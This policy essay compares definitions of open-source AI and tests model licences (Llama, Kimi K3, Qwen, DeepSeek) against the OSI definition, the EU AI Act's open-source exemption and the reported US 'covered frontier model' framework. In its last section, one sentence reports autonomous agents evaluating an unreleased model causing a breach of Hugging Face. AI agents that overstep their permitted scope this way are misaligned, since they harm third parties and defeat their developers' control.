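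The case for requiring the data is that a description cannot replace it. A description may contain mistakes or leave out something embarrassing, and a researcher looking for bias or stolen text needs to search the data itself. Lists of public sources also go out of date as web pages change and disappear. The definition does not specify when data counts as unshareable, so a developer could call data unshareable when it would prefer to keep it private.

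Its central test is also expensive to apply. The only sure way to find out whether a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system is to try, which on the figures above would cost $1.6 million for Olmo 3 and over thirty times as much for Llama 3.1 405B. It is also unclear how close a system must be to count as "substantially equivalent". In practice, reviewers have to read the description and judge whether it seems detailed enough.

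A post on All Things Open, a site for open-source developers, defends the definition on legal grounds. EU copyright exceptions let developers train on some copyrighted material but not redistribute it, so requiring them to publish their training data could force them to break the law. The requirement would also limit open-source models to smaller datasets and rule out any model trained on private data, such as medical records.

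This explains why many developers cannot publish their data, but it doesn't show that their models should count as open source. A software company that can't publish its source code because it licensed some of it from someone else can't call its program open source either. The Free Software Foundation made a similar point about models trained on medical records. It accepted that developers may have a moral reason to withhold the records and that using such a model may be excusable, but it would still call the model nonfree.

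A better defence of the OSI's position is that weights, unlike compiled programs, can be modified without the data. Users of an open-source model would have the weights, all the code and a good account of the data, which is enough for most changes they are likely to make but not for a full audit. The definition will therefore tend to satisfy people who mainly want to modify models, but not those who mainly want to study them. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward*, a sympathetic assessment, also concludes that the open-source perspective is insufficient for data, because questions about data affect other fields, such as open education and open culture.

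Companies have complained that the definition is too strict. When it came out, a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that Meta disagreed with it and that there was no single definition of open source AI. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, objected to a "one size fits all" approach because he thinks there is a spectrum of openness.

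The definition excludes most well-known open-weight models. When the OSI tested it on existing models, those that passed included EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo and Google's T5, which are mainly of interest to researchers. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Commercial developers regard their choice of training data as a trade secret, and a detailed list of sources would also help copyright owners sue them.

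However, developers can still release weights alone and accurately call the model "open-weight". Under the definition, they just can't call it open source. That strictness is a burden only when a law or a customer gives some benefit to open-source models alone. Whether the definition is too strict then depends on the reason for the benefit. If a government wants to reward developers for letting outsiders inspect their work, there is little reason to include models with secret data. If it only wants small companies to have models they can adapt, weights with a permissive licence may be enough.

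### Grading openness by degrees

Graded schemes avoid a single line between open and closed. The Linux Foundation published the Model Openness Framework in March 2024. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), it has 17 items, 15 of which are components from the development of a model, and the OSI's proposed definition drew on 11 of them. The framework sorts models into three classes:

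- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation, including a description of the data.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, testing and running the model.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data, a full research paper and checkpoints.

A model qualifies for a class only if its developer releases every part the class requires under a suitable open licence. If a developer published all its training data but kept its training code secret, the model would stay in Class III. The OSI's definition falls between Class II and Class I, since it requires the code and a thorough description of the data but not the data itself.

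Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse use a scorecard instead. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), they rated more than 45 text and image generators as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 features, including training data, weights, licence, documentation and access methods. BLOOMZ, a model from a large research collaboration, ranked near the top, and Meta's Llama models ranked near the bottom.

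They found that many models advertised as open source were open-weight at best, and that developers were especially likely to withhold information about training and fine-tuning data. They concluded that a single feature, such as a model's licence, is not enough to justify calling the model open.

A scorecard is more informative than a class or a yes-or-no answer because it shows exactly what is missing, but adding up the marks loses some of that information. The public version of the table ranks models by total score, with one point for each open feature and half a point for each partly open one. A developer that withholds its training data loses one point, which it can make up by offering an API (a way for other programs to use the model over the internet). Companies with completely closed models also offer APIs. The Model Openness Framework's classes do not allow this kind of compensation,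 but they treat a developer that misses one requirement the same as one that misses several.

### Open-washing

*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's argument that companies open-wash to gain the reputation and users that come with open source without meeting its standards. The paper also quotes Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, who said of Llama 2 that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

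*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own hardware. It found that members were well aware of the missing data and code and the restrictive licences in "open" releases, and debated them, but used the models anyway because even partly open releases were useful to them. The paper accepts that misuse of "open source" matters but argues that critics should be more precise about what counts as open-washing.

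However, forum members who argue about licences as a hobby are among the hardest people to mislead. A procurement officer or legislator who reads "open source" in a press release is less likely to look for the training data. So although the study is good evidence that partial openness has value, it is weak evidence that loose labels do no harm.

### Five models compared

Five open-weight models show how far the definitions disagree. Olmo 3 dates from November 2025 and gpt-oss, OpenAI's pair of downloadable language models, from August 2025. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma models are from 2026. Google was still building new models on Gemma 4 in December, when it released one that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*).

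| Model | Developer's description | Licence for the weights | Training data | Training code | Meets the OSI's definition? | Model Openness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | "Fully open" | Apache 2.0 | Published | Published | Apparently yes | Apparently Class I |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | "Open-weight" | Apache 2.0 | Not published | Not published | No | Class III at most |
| DeepSeek V4 | "Open-sourced" | MIT | Not published | Some tools | No | Class III at most |
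| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | "Open" and "open weight" | Moonshot's own | Not published | Some tools | No | None |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | "Open" | Apache 2.0 | Not published | Not published | No | Class III at most |

All five models are open-weight, and four have licences that let people do almost anything with the weights. Only Olmo 3 appears to meet the OSI's definition. The developers of gpt-oss, DeepSeek V4 and Gemma 4 describe their data only in general terms, so whether those models qualify even for Class III depends on how much description a reviewer demands.

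Ai2 defines a "fully open" model as one whose training data, code and weights are all public, and it names Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as other examples. Fully open models are much smaller than the largest open-weight ones. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five more fully open models in November 2026, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters, while the open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

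OpenAI accurately describes gpt-oss as open-weight, but "OSS" usually stands for open-source software, so the name suggests a broader kind of openness. DeepSeek (2026) announced that the preview of V4 was "open-sourced". This is true of the rights granted, since the MIT licence is a standard open-source licence, but the release does not meet the OSI's definition because DeepSeek has not supplied the data information or the complete training code. DeepSeek has continued to use the MIT licence for later releases, including V4.1-Flash in September (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*).

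Moonshot has described its models more carefully as its licence has become stricter. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one extra condition. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. It is debatable whether that condition is compatible with open source. The OSI has approved a software licence that requires on-screen credit, but Moonshot's condition applied only to products above those thresholds. Moonshot called a later model in the series, K2 Thinking, an "open-source thinking model".

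Moonshot AI's licence for K3 keeps the display rule and adds a restriction on companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The licence exempts purely internal use. Businesses that only build K3 into a feature of their own product do not count as selling access to it.

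The restriction depends on a company's total revenue, not on what it earns from Kimi. Huxiu points out that a start-up earning $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models would not need an agreement, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue would need one as soon as it offered K3. A licence with this condition fails the OSI's requirement that anyone may use the system without asking permission. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, praises Moonshot for consistently calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source". The company's Chinese announcement, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*, likewise says that Moonshot is "open-sourcing" three of the tools used in training but only "releasing" the weights.

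A company's choice of words is a poor guide to what it has released. The strictest of the five licences comes with one of the most careful descriptions, and one of the most permissive comes with a claim that the OSI would reject.

A company's name is also a poor guide to whether a model is open. Huxiu's survey of Chinese developers in August 2026 found that Alibaba had put a revenue limit in the licence for its largest new model, Qwen3.8-Max, while releasing the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. MiniMax relaxed its terms, from banning commercial use of M2.7 without permission to requiring an agreement for M3 only above $20 million in revenue. Any legal test for openness therefore has to apply to a particular release, not to a developer or model family.

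### Whether openness spreads power

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), Widder, Whittaker and West dispute the claim, often made by supporters of open models, that openness makes AI more democratic. They accept that openness can make a model easier to examine, reuse and extend. But building and running large models also takes chips, data, skilled workers and a way to reach customers, and a few large companies control most of these. Publishing the weights does not change that. It can even help those companies, because they can build outsiders' free improvements to the models and tools into their own products.

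Their argument applies even to a perfectly open model, so a stricter definition of open source would not answer it. They also warn that powerful companies use claims about openness to shape policy, some saying it helps innovation and democracy and others that it endangers safety.

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a user would need at least twelve of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold them. Most people will use K3 through a company that runs it for them. Willison counted seven such companies on the marketplace OpenRouter soon after the release, and most charged the same price as Moonshot.

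Moonshot is using its licence to try to get a share of that business. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million limit "comically low" and says that almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. That may be too sweeping, since Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of access to models, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. But the big platforms are certainly above the limit. Huxiu also reports that Moonshot has discussed revenue shares of up to 30% with companies including Microsoft and DigitalOcean. These negotiations are between a well-funded developer and large hosting companies, and don't involve ordinary users.

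The argument is less convincing for smaller models. Ai2 says some versions of Olmo 3 can run on a laptop, and members of r/LocalLLaMA value being able to run models without depending on a supplier. Open weights have also helped companies, such as Cursor, that could not have trained a leading model from scratch.

Even for large models, open weights give users some bargaining power. When DeepSeek released the final version of V4-Pro in August 2026, it kept the MIT licence but raised its own peak-hour prices by 350%, according to Huxiu. Customers of a closed model would have had to pay the new price or switch models, but DeepSeek's customers could also run V4-Pro themselves or pay another company to run it, if whoever ran it had enough chips.

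## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own test for open source, so a model that fails the Open Source Initiative's definition can still qualify. The Act exempts open-source developers from some duties, mainly in two articles. Article 2(12) covers AI systems (finished products such as chatbots), and Article 53(2) covers the general-purpose models inside them.

None of the Act's articles defines "free and open-source". The law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024) points out that this gives the European Commission some flexibility in interpreting the phrase. The fullest description is in the Act's explanatory recitals, which are not binding. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) quotes Recital 102, under which users must be able to "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" a model. The licence may still require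 them to credit the developer and to keep the same or comparable terms if they redistribute the model.

### Article 2(12) and open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, according to the July 2026 text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices, or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots and image generators.

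These exceptions remove nearly all of the exemption's effect. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs as high-risk, so an open-source CV sorter will have to meet the same requirements as a commercial one. An open-source "nudification" app, which makes fake nude pictures of real people, falls under a ban that starts in December 2026. An open-source chatbot must still make it clear to users that they are talking to a machine. The exemption still covers products like spam filters and AI features in video games, but Osborne notes that the Act imposes no duties on their developers anyway.

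Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components from documenting them for the makers of high-risk systems, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models.

Some developers of open models fall outside the Act for reasons unrelated to their licence. Article 2(6) excludes models developed solely for scientific research. The duties for general-purpose models apply only to developers who supply a model as part of a commercial activity, which can include supplying it for free. Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide from the largest platform for sharing models, says the duties are unlikely to cover hobbyists but calls the exact boundary a somewhat open question.

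### Article 53(2) and open-source models

Article 53 gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties, and Article 53(2) lifts two of them for open-source models. Article 54(6) also lifts the requirement that non-EU developers of these models appoint a representative in the EU.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for regulators on request | Yes | No | Yes |
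| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give two reasons for the exemption: open models help research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes the weights with information on the model's architecture and use has already been transparent. But publishing a model reveals little about its training data or whether its developer respected copyright. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page gives this as the reason for keeping the requirements for a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The policy must include a way to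 identify and respect notices from copyright owners who do not want their work mined for data.

### Why systemic risk cancels the exemption

Recital 104 also explains the last column of the table. If a model presents a systemic risk, its transparency and open-source licence are not a sufficient reason to exempt its developer. The rationale for the exemption is that publication makes some paperwork unnecessary, but publishing a model's weights does not show that anyone has tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and no one can recall the weights afterwards.

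The exemption therefore helps only models trained with between about 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, a model usually isn't general-purpose, so it doesn't have the duties that the exemption lifts. Above it, the Act presumes systemic risk and the exemption no longer applies. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the upper limit, so even a fully open licence would not exempt it.

In August 2025, Hugging Face could not name any model that had both a free and open-source licence and systemic risk, so cancelling the exemption for models with systemic risk had little practical effect at that time. The cancellation will matter more as open-weight models take more compute to train. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP in its current review, it would also extend the open-source exemption to models trained with up to ten times as much compute, unless it designated them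 individually.

Cancelling the exemption for the largest open-weight models also removes the Act's incentive for their developers to choose a permissive licence. A company training a model well above 10^25 FLOP cannot use the exemption whatever its licence, so it can add commercial restrictions without taking on more duties under Article 53. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and a licence that limits large resellers, may be an example if its training passed the threshold.

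### What the licence must allow

The Commission's guidelines interpret the Act as requiring four rights. A licence that leaves out any one of them fails:

- **Access.** Anyone interested can get the model without paying. The developer may verify users for safety or security, but may not unfairly discriminate against people, for example by country of origin.
- **Use.** The developer will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model, or to charge them for using it.
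- **Modification.** Anyone may change the model, again without paying.
- **Distribution.** Anyone may pass on the model or a modified version, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the author.

A licence may require people who distribute the model to keep the same terms. If it doesn't, they may sell their own modified versions under a closed licence. If a company does this and changes the model enough to become a provider under the Commission's one-third rule, it does not inherit the exemption, because its own version has to pass the test.

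Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if, for example, it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbids redistribution, requires another licence above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The guidelines are less clear about bans on harmful uses. One paragraph says that a licence should not restrict use, except to ensure credit and matching terms. A later paragraph lets developers forbid uses that would pose "a significant risk to public safety, security, or fundamental rights". Such bans must be proportionate and objective, and must not unfairly target particular groups. A ban on making biological weapons would almost certainly qualify, but a ban on "unethical" uses probably would not. Many licences have long lists of forbidden uses that fall between these two, and the guidelines give no examples.

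Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 shows another gap. It requires products with more than 100 million monthly users to display the model's name. The Commission allows developers to require credit but rejects restrictions that depend on the number of users, and this is a credit requirement that depends on the number of users. The licence probably qualifies for the exemption, because no one needs further permission, but a regulator could reasonably decide otherwise. Kimi K3's licence clearly does not qualify, because it requires some companies to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

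### What counts as charging money

The European Commission's *Recital 103* page denies the exemption to models that a developer sells or "otherwise" monetises. The guidelines treat each of the following as monetisation:

- making the model free for academics but charging businesses or large users;
- making users buy support, training or maintenance to get access;
- offering the model only on the developer's own website, and charging for access or showing paid advertisements there;
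- collecting personal data as a condition of access, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure and makes no money from it.

A developer may sell optional services, including a premium version of the model with extra features. DeepSeek can therefore charge for access to a model it hosts, as long as people can also download the weights and run them elsewhere. There is also an exception for transactions between microenterprises, the EU's term for its smallest firms.

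The guidelines count technical support as monetisation only if users must buy it, but the recital does not include that condition. Read literally, the recital would exclude any company that sells support for its own open model, which is a common open-source business model. The Commission's narrower reading is more sensible, but a court would not have to accept it. The Commission is stricter than the recital on personal data, since the recital also lets developers use the data to improve software compatibility or interoperability.

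### What the developer must publish

Besides the weights, a developer must publish information on the model's architecture and usage. This information must be clear and specific enough for people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must at least cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers can often meet this condition with a model card, the description that normally accompanies a model on sites like Hugging Face. Developers do not have to publish their training data or training code, or explain how they trained and tested the model.

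The Commission promised to update the guidelines as technology and the market change, but the July 2025 version still appears to be current. The EU has since amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's page on Article 53, which marks the amendments, shows none to the open-source exemption and still links to guidelines with the same title. Article 2(12) also reads the same as when Osborne quoted it in April 2025.

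### The Llama licence, clause by clause

Meta has promoted its Llama models as open source for years. Fortune (2023) quoted Mark Zuckerberg saying at the release of Llama 2 that "open source drives innovation", and noted that a clause in the licence shut out Meta's largest rivals. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (April 2025) contain the same clause.

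| Term or practice | Commission's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free right to use, copy, modify and distribute | The four rights | Passes, before the exceptions |
| Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | No extra licence above a number of users | Fails |
| No rights to multimodal Llama 4 models for people and companies based in the EU | Anyone may obtain the model | Fails |
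| Users must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy | Only proportionate safety restrictions | Doubtful |
| Products must display "Built with Llama" | Credit is allowed | Passes |
| Names of models built with Llama must begin with "Llama" | Limited conditions, such as credit | Doubtful |
| Download form, with data shared under Meta's privacy policy | Personal data only for security | Probably fails |
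| Weights and a model card, but no training data | Weights, architecture and usage information | Passes |

The 700 million limit applies to a company's monthly users, including those of its affiliates, in the month before a model's release. A company that grows past the limit later keeps its rights, so the clause affects only a few of the world's largest companies. The clause still disqualifies the licence, because it matches one of the Commission's examples almost exactly. Meta could argue in court that Article 53(2) requires only a licence that "allows for" use and distribution, which Llama's does for nearly everyone. But under the recital, users must be able to do these things "freely", and Meta has sole discretion to refuse a company above the limit.

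The exclusion of Europeans even more clearly fails the exemption's conditions. Meta's policy for Llama 4 denies individuals domiciled in the EU, and companies with their main place of business there, the licence's rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. They may still use products that others have built with the models. According to The Decoder, Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" surrounding the AI Act. Meta could argue that it has not placed these models on the EU market, in which case it would have no duties under Article 53 and would not need an exemption.

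The acceptable-use policy is harder to judge. Some of its bans may meet the Commission's test for safety terms, but others seem too broad. For example, it forbids using Llama to write fake reviews, which is dishonest but not a significant risk to public safety. Even if Meta removed the user limit and the European exclusion, the licence might not qualify for the exemption because of such bans.

Hugging Face's guide lists one of the smaller Llama 3 models as not exempt. No authority appears to have ruled on the question, and there has been little pressure on any to do so. Llama 4 and the earlier Llama models came out before August 2025, so Meta has until August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules for any of them it placed on the EU market.

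The Open Source Initiative (OSI) also rejects the licence. *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argues that nobody needs the OSI's new AI definition to see the problem, because Llama 3's licence already fails the older principles for software: it does not allow use for any purpose, discriminates against some users, and restricts fields of activity. The OSI calls Meta's use of "open source" false and describes it as open-washing. Meta does not accept that there is a single definition of open source AI, as it said when the OSI's definition appeared in 2024.

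Ali Farhadi, head of Ai2, agrees with the OSI about the label. The Decoder quotes him as saying that his institute celebrates Llama but that the models "are just not open source". Ai2 develops competing models, so it benefits from a strict definition, but the Commission's guidelines lead to the same conclusion.

### A permissive licence under the same test

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, under the Apache 2.0 licence in 2026. The licence grants all four rights and does not limit the number of users, forbid particular uses or exclude any region. Hugging Face expects Apache 2.0 and MIT licences to qualify for the exemption. The exemption allows Alibaba to sell access to its own hosted copy because anyone can download the weights instead.

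The model is also probably below the threshold for systemic risk. With 27 billion parameters, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives the number of training tokens that would take it to 10^25 FLOP:

D ≈ 10^25 ÷ (6 × 27 × 10^9) ≈ 62 trillion tokens

Alibaba trained the earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training Qwen3.8-27B on the same amount of data would take about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so Alibaba could add a good deal of reinforcement learning before reaching the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

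If Alibaba has published adequate information on the model's architecture and use, it does not have to prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative in Europe. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Alibaba's larger model, Qwen3.8-Max, does not qualify for the exemption because its licence has a revenue limit.

### Compared with the Open Source AI Definition

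The Commission's test is looser than the OSI's definition in some ways and stricter in others.

| Question | Commission's guidelines | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|
| May the licence forbid harmful uses? | Yes, if the ban is proportionate and concerns safety | No |
| May it make the largest companies ask permission? | No | No |
| May the developer charge for a copy? | No, except between microenterprises | No rule against it |
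| Must the developer release its training code? | No | Yes |
| Must it describe the training data in detail? | Not as a condition of the exemption | Yes |

The difference over harmful uses matters more in practice than the difference over charging. The OSI requires licences to allow use for any purpose, so a model whose licence forbids cyberattacks is not open source under the OSI's definition, but it could still qualify for the European exemption. The difference over charging affects few developers, because anyone who buys a copy under an open-source licence can give it away.

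The Commission asks for much less on data. Every provider of a general-purpose model, open or closed, must publish a summary of the model's training data, so the summary does not distinguish open models from others. Publishing it is also not a condition of the exemption, so a developer of an open model that failed to do so would break the law but would still be exempt from the documentation duties. The Act requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary" on an official template, which is less demanding than the OSI's requirement for data information.

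### Whether the exemption rewards open-washing

Some critics suspect that companies call their models open source to benefit from the Act. In April 2025, Willison found it credible that Meta used the term partly for this reason. It was probably not the original reason, because Zuckerberg was already using the term in July 2023, a year before the Act entered into force. In July 2025, the Commission's guidelines excluded licences with a user limit like Llama's from the exemption. The exemption depends on the licence and on what the developer publishes, so calling a model open source in a press release does not change the developer's duties.

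The charge of open-washing is stronger against models that qualify for the exemption. Alibaba can keep the training data and code for Qwen3.8-27B secret and still get the same exemption as Ai2, which published both for Olmo 3. *MusGO* (2025), a framework for grading the openness of music models, reports that some advocates of open data consider even the OSI's definition a form of open-washing because it does not require developers to release the training data itself. The EU test requires even less, and it gives developers that have released their weights no reason to release more.

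A stricter test of openness, such as the OSI's definition, might make the exemption useful to almost no one. The few models that meet that definition come mostly from research groups, and Article 2(6) already exempts those developed only for scientific research. A test based on licences is also much quicker to apply than one based on data descriptions, since a lawyer can read a licence in an hour.

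Many publishers do not meet even the modest test. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form. In the paper's own collection of about three million model repositories, a third had no model card. These figures overstate the problem, because many of the repositories probably hold small or experimental models that the Act's model rules do not cover. But they suggest that not all publishers yet choose a proper licence and write a usable description.

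Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also searched Hugging Face for mentions of the Act up to September 2026. They found just over 1,500 relevant records among more than four million repository cards, a million discussions and 73 million descriptions of changes. Most statements about compliance concerned who was responsible rather than how they complied. Misjudging the exemption has become more costly. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

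More fundamentally, the reasons for the exemption do not justify everything it exempts developers from. Publishing weights and instructions can give other companies most of the information they need to build on a model, but it cannot replace the technical documentation for regulators, which must describe how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found. A developer can therefore be exempt from documenting its training because it is "transparent", while revealing nothing about that training beyond the data summary. The Commission can still request information or evaluate the model, but the developer does not have to keep documentation ready.

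Transparency also doesn't explain why foreign developers of open models don't need a representative in the EU. A representative gives regulators someone to contact, which published weights do not. The waiver makes sense for a small foundation abroad with no European business, but it also applies to Alibaba.

To correct this, lawmakers could keep the exemption from providing information to other companies, but exempt developers from documenting their models for regulators only if they publish an account of their training and test results. They could also waive the requirement to appoint a representative only for small organisations. These changes would not involve adopting the OSI's definition or asking anyone to publish data.

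## The unpublished US definition of a "covered frontier model"

The EU's AI Act withdraws its open-source exemption from the most capable models. The US federal government, by contrast, has reportedly left open models out of its category for the most capable models, the "covered frontier model". President Trump created the category in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. His administration finished a framework for applying it in August but has not published the text. Outsiders have had to rely on the order, people who attended private briefings, and how officials treated new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that summer.

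### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross that threshold, after consulting other officials.

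The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate, so the label marks a model as useful to defenders as well as dangerous.

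The 30 days run until the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", not to the public. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else, so the total delay before public release can be longer than 30 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the government's review, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation.

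Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision about its model cannot use the order to challenge it in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The order only names the officials who will define the term and the kind of ability they must measure. That ability is narrower than what President Biden's 2023 order covered, which included helping someone make biological or chemical weapons. Under Trump's order, a model that could do this counts only if it is also good at cyberattacks.

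### What is known of the August framework

In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the framework was ready by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, staff from those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and a few others went through the final version at the White House.

Axios' *Scoop* cites several people briefed on the meetings who said the framework defines a covered frontier model by three conditions: it is closed-source, it has state-of-the-art capabilities, and it poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said the same. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports,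 citing three people, that the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. All these sources are anonymous, and some may be the same people, but no published account contradicts them.

During a review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who used it, and limit its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. These terms make the label a burden, because a company that normally uses its newest model for its own research might have to stop doing so for up to a month.

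Even the companies that were shown the document have to rely on memory for its exact wording, because the White House did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a follow-up report from September. One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean".

The White House has resisted calls to publish the framework. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework's release in a letter (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still described the framework as unpublished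 on 13 October, and no official text was publicly known by early December.

### How the reported definition differs from the order

| | Executive Order 14409 | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Above a classified threshold | "State-of-the-art", undefined |
| Kind of danger | Cyberattacks | National security risks, undefined |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Who judges | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |

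The two definitions may be compatible. If officials use the NSA's threshold to measure national security risk, the framework adds two conditions to the one in the order. Otherwise, a model could be a covered frontier model under the order but fall outside the framework that the order created for such models.

The state-of-the-art condition has the usual weakness of a definition by rank, which is that a model's status depends on how capable its competitors are. This matters most for companies just behind the leaders. If a smaller company's model barely passed the NSA's threshold in 2027, after the leaders had moved further ahead, the model would meet the order's test but fall outside the framework. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

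"National security risks" is vague in a different way, because the condition sets no minimum level of risk. Almost any capable model poses some risk to national security, since a spy can use it to translate stolen documents. The condition therefore excludes hardly any capable models.

Vague terms do less harm in a voluntary scheme than in a law with fines, because a company that guesses wrong has not broken any rule. The order also specifically allows a developer in doubt to ask the government. This is reasonable for a programme with a handful of participants who talk to officials every week. It works less well for a company that officials did not invite, and it gives the public no way to tell which models the government has examined.

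The framework is also poorly suited to dangers that arise before release. Nolan reports that OpenAI traced a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face to autonomous agents that were evaluating an unreleased model. The review period comes shortly before a planned release, and officials want nearly finished models. A model that a company is still developing, or plans to keep for its own use, could cause harm without reaching review.

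### "Closed-source" as part of the definition

The meaning of "closed-source", one of the three conditions, depends on what counts as open. Read literally, it could include DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which fail the Open Source Initiative's definition. Dahlkamp and colleagues' sources said that open-weight models are exempt too, which suggests that the test is whether people can download the weights. It is not known whether a restrictive licence, such as the one for Moonshot's Kimi K3, makes a difference.

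The greater problem is that the framework covers models that companies offer only through their own services, but not models whose weights they publish. If two such models are equally good at breaking into computers, the government has more reason to test the one with published weights before release, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards.

### A model that is announced as open but not yet released

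Suppose an American company announces in March that it will publish the weights of a powerful new model in April. In March only the company has the weights, so in one sense the model is still closed. Whether the framework covers it depends on whether "closed-source" describes the model's current state or how its developer plans to release it.

Axios reports that the framework should not be interpreted as restricting open models "once they've been released". That wording protects models people can already download but would still allow a review in March. Testing the model then would also make sense, because March is the company's last chance to fix a problem or withhold the weights.

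But the framework applies only to unreleased models. If they all counted as closed, the exclusion of open models would exclude nothing. The exclusion has an effect only if "closed-source" refers to how a company plans to release its model, so the company in this example is probably outside the framework.

A test based on a company's plans is easy to get around. A company could announce an open release, skip the review, and then sell access to the model instead. It could also offer the model through its own service in April and publish the weights in June, and it is unclear whether the framework would treat the model as closed until June. A drafter could solve both problems by applying the exemption only once people can download the weights.

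The answer also matters to developers that want a review. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models, or what would happen if they did.

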